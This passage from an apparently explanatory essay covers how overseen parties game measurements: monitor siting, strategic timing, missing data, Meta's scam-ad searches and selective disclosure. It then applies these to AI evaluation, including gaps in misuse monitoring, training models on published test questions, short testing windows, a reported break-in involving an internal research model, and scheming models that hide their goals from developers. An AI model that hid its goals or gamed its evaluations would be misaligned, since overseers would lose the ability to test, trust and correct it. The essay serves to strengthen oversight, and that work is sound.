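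The comparison is limited to three reports from one season, and Reed and colleagues' impression is that reports have become more detailed over time. Grading the reports also took judgement, although the researchers invited the companies to object before settling the grades.

### OpenAI's research intern

A developer benefits if its model looks weak in tests for dangerous abilities and strong in announcements of progress. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6 it announced that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI judged itself against its own target, using its own definition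 and measurements.

Much of the evidence was about how heavily staff used AI agents. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every eight hours of human work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

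Agents therefore completed fewer than half of those tasks unaided. If OpenAI had defined an intern as a system that does most day-long tasks without help, the same data would have shown that its agents fell short. Its actual definition requires no particular success rate and puts no limit on human help, so it would be hard for a capable system not to meet it.

OpenAI was fairly open about this. It published the intervention rate, wrote that its figures "can be hard to interpret", and used a framework from Epoch AI, an outside research group, to sort the agents' work into stages of research. It has also called for AI companies to be legally required to disclose such progress. But outsiders could not check the underlying records.

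### Would an outside definition have helped?

The best argument for letting the overseen party define success is that it knows the work best. Outsiders sometimes get definitions wrong. In 2017 the Home Office told police to record two crimes when a case included harassment or stalking alongside another offence. It reversed the rule in 2023, and the Office for Statistics Regulation found that forces considered that year's changes sensible and long overdue. The argument is even stronger in AI, because the science of testing is young and a fixed threshold may soon turn out to measure the wrong thing. Reed and colleagues accept that developers can have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, but ask them to publish in advance an indicative set of worrying results, which developers could revise later.

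In some of these cases, outsiders would have caught the problem if they had set the definition. Requiring schools to count nearly every enrolled pupil makes it much harder for them to raise their averages with exemptions, because outsiders can compare the number of tests with the enrolment list. The harder virology test did show o3's improvement, and SecureBio could run it without OpenAI's records because it had access to the model. For the research intern, an outsider could have set a required success rate and a limit on human help a year ahead. That would have prevented a lenient reading of the results, but OpenAI would still have supplied the results.

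The police already had an outside definition, but they still failed to record a fifth of the crime reported to them. An audit exposed the gap by starting from the incidents reported to the police, before any officer had decided what to record. Phoenix also followed a national definition on paper. If that definition had measured waits from the patient's first recorded request, false desired dates would have made no difference, but patients whose requests sat in a drawer would still have been left out of the data. In Argentina, a better definition would have achieved little while the government controlled the people who applied it.

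An outside definition works best when the overseer also has a list of cases that the overseen party did not compile, or can run the test independently. This also applies to laws that require AI companies to report serious incidents, if the company decides which incidents are serious. The overseen party's expertise is a good reason to consult it about a definition, and even to let it write the first draft, but a much weaker reason to let it change the definition after seeing the results or decide unchecked which cases the definition covers.

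## Choosing where to measure

Even when an outsider defines what to measure, the overseen party may choose where. Selective siting means placing sensors or tests where one expects good results, as the company in the ten-site example did when it measured four clean sites. In a related practice, cleaning near the sensor, the overseen party knows where a sensor has been placed and reduces pollution only around it.

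Selective siting and cleaning near the sensor both produce clean readings. With selective siting, the monitored places were already cleaner than the rest when the sensors were installed, whereas places that are cleaned because they have a sensor may start out typical and then improve faster than the rest. Telling the two apart requires data on unmonitored places from before and after the sensors were installed.

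Choosing sites at random stops the company from picking which sites are measured, but the company can still clean up just the measured sites. Suppose the overseer draws four of the ten sites at random, one of the four is bad, and the readings average 42.5 units. The company then fits a filter at that site and cuts its emissions from 80 units to 30. The average reading falls by 12.5, to 30, but the true average across all ten sites falls by only 5, from 45 to 40, so the readings overstate the improvement.

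### Air monitors in American counties

Under the US Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common air pollutants, and state and local agencies run the monitors that show whether each county complies. These agencies oversee factories, but they are also overseen, because the EPA judges their areas using monitors the agencies placed themselves. Failing is expensive because the state must write a plan to bring the area into compliance, and new industrial projects there must use the technology with the lowest achievable emissions, whatever it costs (Sun 2025, *Go with the Wind*).

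The federal rules give the agencies a lot of freedom in placing monitors. According to Resources for the Future's *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network*, a metropolitan area of more than a million people needs only three monitors for fine particles (PM2.5), even if its levels are near or above the limit. One must be near a road and one where the agency expects the highest concentrations. The EPA has to approve the network, but many places have hardly any monitors to distribute. *Equity in the Distribution of Regulatory PM2.5 Monitors* (Haskell-Craig, Josey and colleagues, 2024) found a PM2.5 monitor in only 612 of 3,107 counties. Lexington, Kentucky, and Greensboro, North Carolina, are about the same size, and the county around each has a single monitor. Lexington's is in and near neighbourhoods with many Black residents, while fewer live around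 Greensboro's.

The economists Corbett Grainger and Andrew Schreiber studied how agencies choose monitoring sites, using satellite estimates of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that is produced by burning fuel and helps form ozone. According to Resources for the Future, they and a co-author, Chang, found in 2018 that some monitors seemed to be in places with less pollution than elsewhere in the county, such as upwind of major sources. A follow-up, Grainger and Schreiber's *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?* (2019), divided the map into small cells and looked at counties that received a new ozone monitor in a given year between 2005 and 2015. It compared the cells that received a monitor with cells that might have received one but didn't.

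In counties over the federal limit, a cell one standard deviation dirtier than average was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to get a new state or local monitor. The effect looks small partly because there are many cells for each new monitor. In counties that met the limit, the effect was almost exactly zero. On average, agencies there placed monitors as if pollution made no difference, rather than favoring the cleanest cells, even though finding the worst air is one of the network's purposes. In counties over the limit, the effect of pollution was also larger where poverty was high, but this difference disappeared in counties that met the limit.

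This pattern fits a strategic motive, because a county that complies could lose that status, while one that has already failed loses less from another bad reading. But federal rules also require more monitoring where levels are near or above the limit, which could produce some of the same pattern without any intent to hide pollution. Monitor placement may also affect a county's status, since a county with monitors in dirty places is more likely to fail. This is a bigger problem for comparisons of existing monitors than of new ones, because a county generally has its status before a new monitor arrives.

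Indianapolis has five PM2.5 monitors across 400 square miles but none in the urban core, where traffic is among the heaviest, according to Undark's *To Skirt Air Pollution Oversight, States Can Play Hide and Seek* (2022). Grainger told the magazine that state regulators may want to avoid the cost of reducing pollution. EPA officials disagreed and pointed to their siting guidelines, and Indiana's environment department said that trees, buildings and a lack of electricity rule out some otherwise ideal locations. Using satellite data, Alan Krupnick, an economist at Resources for the Future, and a colleague calculated that the network had missed 54 counties, home to 25 million people, that violated the PM2.5 standard. Krupnick stresses that such statistics show missed hotspots, not motives.

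The network misses some hotspots because a new source appears where there is no monitor. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) used satellite data to map a rise in nitrogen dioxide over an area where about 116,100 people live, most of them in southern Memphis. The nearest working nitrogen dioxide monitors were 25 and 28 kilometres away, and the satellite detected no increase above either of them. This is a serious gap in coverage, but it is not evidence that anyone placed the monitors to avoid the turbines.

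### When the bias runs the other way

An overseer who assumes that the overseen party always hides bad results could correct the data in the wrong direction. The British black-smoke network began in the early 1960s with a fairly balanced design. Officials grouped towns by coal use in homes and industry and by how easily the landscape trapped smoke, then selected towns from each group. They also asked local authorities to put a second monitor as far as possible from any source of pollution.

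The network shrank as the air improved, from more than 1,200 sites in 1971 to about 220 in 1996. It lost almost half its sites in 1981 alone, in a reorganisation intended partly to comply with a new European directive on smoke. Shaddick and Zidek (2012), in *Preferential sampling in long term monitoring of air pollution*, compared the 35 sites that ran throughout 1966–96 with the 1,431 that did not. The 35 tended to be dirtier, with readings 13% higher (uncertainty range 4% to 24%) after allowing for the year and for whether a site was urban or rural.

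In the ten-site example, closing four clean sites would leave six with an average of 55, ten units above the true average, even though no site's emissions had changed. Closing clean sites gradually also makes a real improvement look smaller than it is, because each year's average comes from a dirtier set of sites.

Checking compliance was a legitimate reason to keep the dirty sites. *What Forces Dictate the Design of Pollution Monitoring Networks?* describes a conflict in the American network between checking compliance, which calls for monitors where pollution is highest, and studying pollution's effects, which calls for monitors across a range of pollution levels. Some American agencies put compliance first. *Preferential monitoring site location in the Southern California Air Quality Basin* (2023) quotes the regional agency's reports, which describe its real-time monitors as mostly "clustered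 in the high concentration areas".

A network that monitors the places an agency expects to be dirtiest is useful for catching violations, though it gives a poor estimate of what the average person breathes. If the place the agency honestly expects to be dirtiest is within the limit, other places probably are too. Readings from hand-picked clean sites cannot support that conclusion. The overseer therefore needs to know why each site was chosen, and should use measurements from outside the network to check the direction of any bias.

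### China's monitors and the air around them

In China, city leaders' evaluations have depended partly on environmental targets since 2005, and the government measures a city's progress by averaging the readings from its monitors. A city could therefore gain from putting monitors in parks. Peng (2020), in *Selective siting or strategic cleaning*, a thesis at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared the readings with satellite estimates and found no evidence that cities did so, mainly because the central government chose most of the locations.

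Local governments cleaned up the areas near air-quality monitors first, so those areas gradually became cleaner than their surroundings. Peng traces this to the introduction of automated real-time monitors, which made it almost impossible for local officials to alter the data, as many had done before. Cleaning near the monitors accounted for only about 5% of the fall in PM2.5 that they recorded between 2011 and 2017.

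*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin, Peng and a co-author, 2024) later examined the change in more detail. Cities received automated monitors in three waves from 2012 to 2014, and the paper compared satellite estimates of pollution near the monitors with those farther away, before and after each wave. The two kinds of area had followed similar trends until automation. Afterwards, pollution within three kilometres of a monitor was 3.2% lower than in unmonitored areas. The effect on cities as a whole was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

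*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a separate summary by the same researchers, describes how officials achieved this. It identifies 121 government documents from 72 cities that openly listed measures for the areas near monitors, such as traffic restrictions, coal limits and dust control. Satellite heat readings suggested that industrial activity within three kilometres of a monitor became 10.1% less likely relative to unmonitored areas. The air near monitors also became more humid, which is consistent with crews spraying water there, a practice that *Strategic Capture of Monitors* mentions as a long-standing concern. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities with a history of manipulating data, which suggests that some officials switched from manipulating data to targeting the areas near monitors.

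Central control of siting kept local officials from choosing where the monitors went, but when the sites are fixed and public, officials still know where to concentrate their cleanup. The central government could counter this by moving monitors unpredictably or measuring between them.

Some polluters emit more when the wind carries their smoke away from the monitor. Sun studied American coal-fired power plants and the nearest monitors in a federally managed network, using daily data from 2011 to 2022. When the wind was more favourable in this way by one standard deviation, sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 0.8% and nitrogen oxides by 0.4%. The plants burned no more fuel on those days, so operators most likely switched off some of their pollution controls. Gas-fired plants showed no such pattern, and neither did coal plants whose nearest monitor was in another state, where a bad reading would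 not count against their own regulator. The effects are small, but they appeared even though the government also received hourly emissions figures measured at the plants' chimneys.

### Meta's scam advertisements

The same practice can occur online, where regulators may measure a problem by searching a database. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs the Ad Library, a database of its advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to see how many scams the company let through. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would have reduced fraud but cost it revenue.

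According to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran those searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Their stated aim was to make scam ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, with none on the last four days. A Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the improvement, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then compiled lists of searches that regulators in other countries were likely to run.

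Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters there was nothing misleading about this. He said the company deleted the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams overall. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year.

Stone is right that the deletions were real, and people in Japan who would have seen those advertisements were better off, just as the air near Chinese monitors really was cleaner. But the regulators needed to know whether scams had also declined among advertisements that their usual searches would not find. The search results could not show that once Meta had focused its efforts on those searches. The fall in user reports is better evidence because it does not depend on the regulators' keywords, but Meta collects that figure itself, and it covers only scams that users recognise and report.

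Local results can also mislead when harm moves elsewhere. After Taiwan required advertisers to verify their identity, scam advertisements on Meta's platforms there decreased, but Meta found in internal tests that its systems showed the blocked advertisements more often to users in other countries. A regulator looking only at Taiwan would have counted the whole decrease as a success.

### Where AI monitoring does not reach

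AI developers look for misuse by scanning users' requests and the models' answers. This works only where the developer, or someone acting for it, can see the exchange. Four kinds of use can go unscanned, for different reasons.

| Use | Why the developer may not see it | What the gap depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with zero-retention contracts | The developer agrees not to keep their requests and answers | Customers' privacy, and the terms the developer offers |
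| Models rented through another company's cloud | The cloud company may run the model and hold the records | The contract between the two companies |
| Copies of open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download | Users run them on their own computers | Technology, once the developer has published the model |
| The developer's own internal use | The developer has not recorded or reviewed it | Mainly the developer's choice |

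A hospital or law firm may need a zero-retention contract to protect confidential information, so missing records do not imply that either side has something to hide. An automated filter can still check each request as it arrives without storing it, but investigators who discover a new kind of misuse cannot search earlier conversations for it. Cloud arrangements are easier to change, because the contract can require the cloud company to run the same filters and report how often they are triggered, without sharing customers' text.

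A developer chooses whether to publish a model's weights, but once it does, it cannot monitor or recall the copies. Internal use is much easier to monitor because the models run on systems the developer controls and no outside customer's privacy is at stake. Recording and reviewing everything would take money and staff time, and trade secrets might limit what outsiders could see. But if a developer monitors its customers closely and its own research agents loosely, the reason is probably not technical. This is the gap that most resembles selective siting, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that internal use can already do harm.

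The uses in the table also attract different people. Someone planning a cyberattack has a reason to download an open-weight model or find a less closely watched service, much as the advertisements blocked in Taiwan turned up elsewhere. A developer's reported misuse rate can fall because its safeguards work or because misusers have moved somewhere it doesn't monitor. To interpret the rate, an overseer would need to know what share of all use it covers. A developer can count its own internal sessions, and probably those of its zero-retention customers, without reading them, but nobody can fully count the use of downloaded copies.

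Both practices can distort tests of AI models. A developer sites selectively if it tests a model only in English and as a simple chatbot when it expects worse behaviour in other languages or when the model controls a computer. If an outside evaluator always uses the same published questions, the developer can clean near the sensor by training the model to handle those questions safely without changing how it handles similar ones. An evaluator can check for this by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and keeping them private. If the model does much better on the published set, its score there is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

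## Choosing when to measure, and when to stop

Strategic timing means measuring, or behaving well, at favourable times and not at others. Even an air monitor in the right place records only while it is running, and an outside evaluator with private test questions has to ask them on a particular day. An overseen party that knows the date of a measurement can improve its behaviour for that day, and Volkswagen went further by building cars that recognised an emissions test. An overseen party that runs the instrument can stop it when a bad reading is coming.

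### One day in six

Traditional methods of measuring particle pollution require someone to fit a filter, collect it and send it to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA lets many American sites sample only every sixth day. The dates are the same nationwide, and the agency publishes them on its website before the year begins. From 2001 to 2013, 42% of particle monitors followed this schedule. Two-thirds of people living in counties with any particle monitoring had at least one such site in their county.

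Satellites can also measure pollution on the five days in six when the ground monitors do not. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of observations from a NASA instrument that estimates, at about 10:30 each morning, how much the particles in each ten-kilometre square of air dim the sunlight. Around 1,193 sites that monitor every sixth day, the air held 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The five unmonitored days did not differ detectably from each other. The 1.6% gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends, but the working week cannot explain it, because a six-day cycle falls on every day of the week equally often.

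Zou then looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create one. Sites that sampled every day had no gap. About 800 sites for toxic air pollutants, most of which kept the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to meet, didn't have one either. Agencies also closed 490 six-day sites during the period. The gap around those sites averaged 2.1% while they were running and disappeared once they closed, because pollution rose on the calendar's sampling dates and hardly changed on the others. Somebody had therefore been holding pollution down on monitored days, and the higher pollution on the other five days was the normal level.

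The gap was widest where a high reading would have had the most serious consequences. It exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle average for the previous month had been above 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual limit at the time, and there was no gap when recent readings had been far below that limit.

A site that measures every sixth day misses five-sixths of the year, so the error in its average is five-sixths of the difference between monitored and unmonitored days. At a typical site the error is about 1.3%, which would rarely change whether a county passes. With a 7% gap, the error is nearly 6%. If a gap that size lasted for the three years over which the EPA averages the readings, and ground-level pollution changed in proportion to the satellite's figures, a county with a true average of 15.5 would record about 14.6 and pass.

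Dozens of separate factories are unlikely to have coordinated such a reduction on their own, and they don't usually have the previous month's readings. Local governments do, and they share the consequences of a violation. Many issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking residents to drive less and save energy. An earlier study of the San Francisco area found that these warnings cut traffic by 3% to 3.5%. Zou found that in 346 cities and other areas between 2004 and 2013, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one.

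The chance of a warning on any given day was only about 1%, so the calendar influenced roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, too few to produce the whole pollution gap. But it is hard to see why the calendar would affect warnings at all unless some officials took it into account. Industry probably also contributed where it could. Counties with a lot of wood-product manufacturing were more likely to have large gaps, and those plants run at about 60% of capacity, which makes it easier for them to slow down for a day than for coal-fired power stations, which often run round the clock.

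Sampling every day would remove the opportunity but cost more. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site costs about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 on the six-day calendar. Switching the roughly 600 six-day sites to daily sampling would add some $12 million a year to a network that cost $48 million. Sampling every third day may do nearly as well. The gap at sites on that schedule was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou did detect a response at those far from any daily monitor. Random dates would also help in principle, but technicians need notice to prepare the fieldwork, and they work for the same state and local governments that have a motive to know the dates.

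### One week in March

In 2003 the British government judged emergency departments in English hospitals against a waiting-time target using a single week in March. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood recounted in 2006 that the hospitals knew in advance which week it would be. A hospital could bring in extra staff and postpone planned operations for that week. Its recorded waiting times would then be accurate, but a poor guide to the waits in February or April.

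A city that wants clean readings from a monitor that runs every sixth day has to make an effort about 60 times a year. A hospital had to do it only once, so it could make a much bigger effort, including measures it could not sustain for long. A short measurement at a known time is therefore vulnerable because it covers little time and because improving performance for that time takes little total effort.

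### When a quarter of the readings can be missing

Daily sampling removes the choice of date, but whoever runs the monitor can still fail to record a day. The EPA typically expects a monitor to deliver at least 75% of its scheduled readings each quarter. It has good reasons not to demand all of them, since instruments need calibrating, the power fails and agencies run short of staff. But the EPA then averages the remaining days, which in effect assumes that the air on the missing days was much the same.

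Suppose that 80 days of a 90-day quarter are at 10 micrograms and ten are at 60. The true average is 15.6, above the old annual limit of 15. If the ten bad days go missing, the average falls to 10, and the monitor has still delivered 89% of its readings. The rules would allow another 12 days to go missing.

A local agency that wanted to get under the limit would not have to go nearly that far:

| Bad days lost | Readings delivered | Recorded average |
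|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 15.6 |
| Two | 98% | 14.5 |
| Five | 94% | 12.9 |
| Ten | 89% | 10.0 |

Losing two days of readings is enough to bring a quarter's average under the limit, and few overseers would find 98% completeness suspicious. Doing this in one quarter would not decide a county's status, because the limit applies to a three-year average, but losing two such days every quarter would.

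The daily limit can be just as sensitive. It applies to the 98th percentile of the year's readings, the level that only the worst 2% of days exceed, also averaged over three years. During the period of these studies, the limit was 35 micrograms. If the ten bad days are the only ones in the year, they make up 2.7% of it, and the 98th percentile is 60. If three of them go missing, the other seven make up 1.9% of the recorded days, and that year's 98th percentile drops to 10.

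An agency gains little by letting completeness fall below 75%. Although an area with too little data counts as "unclassifiable", which the EPA in practice treats like compliance, the EPA can still declare a violation based on as few as 11 days of fine-particle readings in a quarter if their average is too high. Which days are missing matters more, and a completeness percentage doesn't show that.

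### The monitor on the firehouse roof

On 9 September 2013, two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, onto the George Washington Bridge closed for five days. The closure was political revenge, officially explained as a traffic study, and it caused long traffic jams. A state-run fine-particle monitor on the roof of a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing from 6 to 18 September, its longest gap in the decade since its installation. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The gap began three days before the lanes closed, which fits a malfunction better than a reaction to the traffic, though it does not rule out a deliberate shutdown.

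Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, left that incident unresolved and tested whether this monitor tended to stop when the authorities expected bad air. They used public pollution warnings to identify those times, because agencies base the warnings on their own forecasts. Jersey City had 21 episodes of warnings between 2007 and 2014. For each one, the economists checked whether the monitor had delivered a reading on the first day of the warning and on each of the 30 days before and after it.

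The monitor delivered a reading on 88% of days well away from a warning. In the seven days centred on a warning, the rate was 10 percentage points lower. On the day of the warning and the day before, it was almost 29 points lower, at about 59%.

With only 21 episodes, chance could produce a pattern like this. To find out how often it would, the economists drew 21 dates at random, none within a month of a real warning, and measured the change around these placebo dates. They repeated the draw 5,000 times. Only 1.4% of the draws gave a change as large as the real one in either direction.

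### Fourteen clusters

Mu and colleagues then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. The monitors all ran on daily schedules and together measured six pollutants. If no agency timed its shutdowns, about 5% of the monitors, or 68, would still show a statistically significant result by chance. The actual share was 11.7%, or about 159, and the excess came from monitors that recorded less around warnings. The total doesn't show which of the 159 are false alarms. The economists call all of them "interesting" and suggest that regulators take a closer look.

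About 60% of these monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas. In and around Phoenix, 23 of the 86 monitors showed the pattern, but very few of the many monitors in Chicago, Sacramento and Philadelphia did. Random breakdowns would not cluster like this, so the clusters suggest that the pattern comes from the practices of particular agencies. A monitor was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to show the pattern if its county was breaking a federal limit or had done so before.

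Zou found no sign at the daily monitors that anyone reduced pollution because it was being measured. Some of the agencies running those monitors apparently had another way to avoid bad readings.

The economists also estimated what the flagged monitors had missed. They filled in fine-particle levels on missing days using other monitors within 20 miles, which was possible for about 39% of missing readings overall. At the flagged monitors, about 23% of the missing days would have been above 15 micrograms and 2.7% above 35. Very high levels were more common on those days than on recorded ones, a difference that did not appear at the other monitors. The economists calculate that each flagged monitor leads to about 7.6 avoidable deaths a year, because counties that should have failed did not have to clean up their air. This figure is much less certain because it is the product of several estimates,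 including how much an extra bad day raises a county's chance of failing and how much cleaner the air gets after it fails.

### Was it maintenance?

The economists showed their results to a scientist and a statistician at the EPA, who suggested that a conscientious agency expecting bad air might take its monitor offline for maintenance so that it works properly when the pollution arrives. Mu and colleagues reply that this doesn't fit the data, because the monitors missed the pollution peaks that the maintenance would have been preparing them for.

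The timing is only partly consistent with maintenance. In Jersey City, readings began to drop off some days before the warnings, as they would if technicians were getting ready, but the biggest loss came on the day of the warning and the day before, when the work should have been finished. Maintenance also does not obviously explain why the pattern was more common in counties that had broken a limit, unless agencies there look after their instruments more carefully. Another innocent explanation, that bad weather both disables monitors and traps pollution, also fits the data poorly. The economists trained several statistical models on temperature, wind, rain and other conditions, and none predicted missing days better than guessing that no day would be missing.

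Intent remains in dispute, but a regulator can act without settling it. A monitor that tends to stop just before bad air arrives understates pollution whether or not anyone intended it, and an agency can service its instruments in a week when the air is clean. The EPA specialists themselves agreed that it was worth telling the agencies concerned that their data looked different from other agencies' data.

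### A week to test a model

An AI developer decides when outsiders first see a new model and how long they have to test it before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators until recently often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Testing the final version means the results apply to the product people use, but it puts the whole evaluation in the busiest weeks of a launch.

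*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that the time evaluators get ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, had a week or less. Testers' comments to Axios suggest that evaluation periods had not lengthened by July 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists Apollo Research, METR and the American government's testing centre among the evaluators without enough time for rigorous tests.

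Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 test runs, and its evaluators can complete 200 runs a day. After five working days, or 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that they have never seen the behaviour. After 20 days, or 4,000 runs, that chance falls below 2%.

This assumes that the evaluators already have the right test. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to design new tests, adapt existing ones or rerun those that failed, so they often find only the obvious problems. A one-week evaluation may therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of danger, however many runs the evaluators fit into it.

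Developers have reasons to prefer short windows. Charnock and colleagues mention release deadlines, the staff needed to supervise outsiders for longer, and the risk that a model may change so much over 20 working days that the version evaluators received is no longer close to the one released. A developer can act on these ordinary commercial and technical concerns without wanting to hide anything, but it still benefits from the weaker test. If a model is still changing a month before release, that is at least as much a reason to test it several times along the way as to wait until the last week.

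AISI suggests testing at intervals across a model's whole life, whenever the risk may have gone up. For example, developers might test when a model in training outperforms the previous best on general tests, when a product gains a new tool such as web search, or when another company releases software that lets users get more out of the model. The timing of tests would then depend on these events instead of the launch date. The developer would still be the first to know about some of them, particularly those during training, so an overseer would depend on the developer to report them.

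### Problems that come before the final version

A longer window before release would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. OpenAI says much of the activity came from a research model it used only internally. Apollo Research argues that testing final versions could not have caught this and similar incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from a developer's own use of a model, for example if the model tries to corrupt the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone does not examine those procedures.

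Apollo also thinks some warning signs may be visible only during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues goals of its own and hides them from its developer. A scheming model will give itself away if it misjudges when to act, or if people can follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A final version that avoids both mistakes would pass an assessment. An earlier checkpoint might not have learned to avoid them yet, so the evidence could be there midway through training and gone by the end.

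Apollo Research says it is very uncertain how likely this is, and that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge outside experiments. It plans to assess training runs itself, so it has an interest in developers agreeing to such assessments.

Its argument about repairs is less speculative. Suppose a developer notices alarming passages in a model's chain of thought, trains the model on more reassuring ones and checks again. Each repair may be reasonable, but if the developer keeps going until the alarming passages are gone, the model's reasoning may only look better. An evaluator who receives only the version at which the developer chose to stop has no way of knowing how many rounds came before it. Apollo therefore wants developers to log each intervention and what prompted it, and to share the log with outside reviewers, with redactions if necessary.

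Earlier testing would also ease the conflict with release dates. Evaluating a final version can delay the launch until the evaluation is finished, but evaluators can examine checkpoints while training continues. The main obstacle is secrecy, because training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable property. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets matter less, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently.

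OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators earlier access to its models. Its first assessments by embedded evaluators, who work inside the company under an agreement, focus on models during training and internal use, according to a company statement quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI as part of this work. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised them "selected" models and training checkpoints. They will see models much earlier in development than most outside evaluators have, though not necessarily at every point they would choose.

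## Reporting some results and not others

An overseen party that cannot choose the date or place of a measurement may still decide who sees the result. For example, a developer can run ten evaluations and publish six. An argument in economics implies that withholding results should not help the developer, because sensible readers will assume the worst about the other four. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and economists call the process it describes unraveling. If unraveling worked reliably, overseers would have little need for disclosure rules.

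### Why silence should not pay

Suppose that AI models come in five equally common levels of safety, from 1 (the worst) to 5 (the best). Each developer knows its model's level and wants readers to rate the model as highly as possible. The argument needs four premises. First, readers can verify whatever a developer publishes, so it can withhold a result but cannot lie about it. Second, publishing is free. Third, readers know that every developer has a result. Fourth, readers work out which developers would gain from silence, and so treat it as bad news.

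If no developer published results, readers would rate every model at the average, 3. A developer at level 5 would gain two points by publishing and one at level 4 would gain one, so both publish. Readers can then infer that the models without published results are at levels 1 to 3, and they rate them at 2, so the developer at level 3 publishes too. The rating for the remaining models falls to 1.5, so the developer at level 2 also publishes. Only the developer at level 1 doesn't publish, and readers rate its model at 1, as they would if it had.

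### When silence does pay

Each premise can easily fail. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 0.6 points would, because competitors learn something from the results. Developers at levels 3, 4 and 5 still publish. A developer at level 2 would gain only half a point by publishing, so it stays silent, as does one at level 1, and readers cannot tell the two apart. In AI, the harm from publishing is often a security risk, since the details of a bioweapons test might help an attacker. A developer with embarrassing results can then give the same reason for staying silent as one with dangerous details.

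Readers also can't rerun most of the tests in a model report, and even a score they could confirm may be the best of many, with the others left out.

The accountant Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling can stop early, even when every reader reasons correctly, if readers cannot tell whether a silent party has any evidence. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level from 1 to 5, and only one of each pair tests its model. The five untested developers, whose models average 3, have no results to publish and cannot prove it. If the tested developers at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, the seven silent models average 18/7, or about 2.6. That is better than either would get by publishing, so both stay silent, while the tested developers at levels 3, 4 and 5 publish.

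Developers can hide poor results this way even when most have tested. If 90% of developers at each level have tested, the tested developers at level 2 publish, but those at level 1 can still stay silent and pass as untested, because readers rate silent developers at about 1.7. Readers of AI model reports are usually worse off, since they seldom know whether the developer ran a test that the report omits. A contract that lets a developer withdraw from an outside assessment without announcing it, or redact the report, leaves readers with the same doubt.

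*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last premise in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it or said nothing. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second when it was more accurate. The first players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much they withheld depended closely on what they expected the second players to guess, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many second players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

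In the five-level example, suppose that readers, out of politeness or inattention, rate silent parties at 2.5. Parties at levels 1 and 2 then stay silent, and readers overrate them by a full point on average. Readers would need feedback to correct this mistake, but people who rely on AI evaluations seldom find out what an unpublished one contained.

The argument also depends on everyone agreeing which results are bad. A high score on a hacking test worries a regulator but impresses a customer who sells security software. If a developer leaves the test out of its report, readers may not know whether it was worried about regulators seeing a high score or customers seeing a low one.

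### The best of 27

Selective reporting doesn't require hiding a whole subject. A developer can run the same test on several versions of a model and publish the highest score. Suppose all the versions are equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance. The standard error measures how far a single score typically strays from the true one. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the best of n scores behaves like this:

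| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score over the truth, in standard errors | Spread of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
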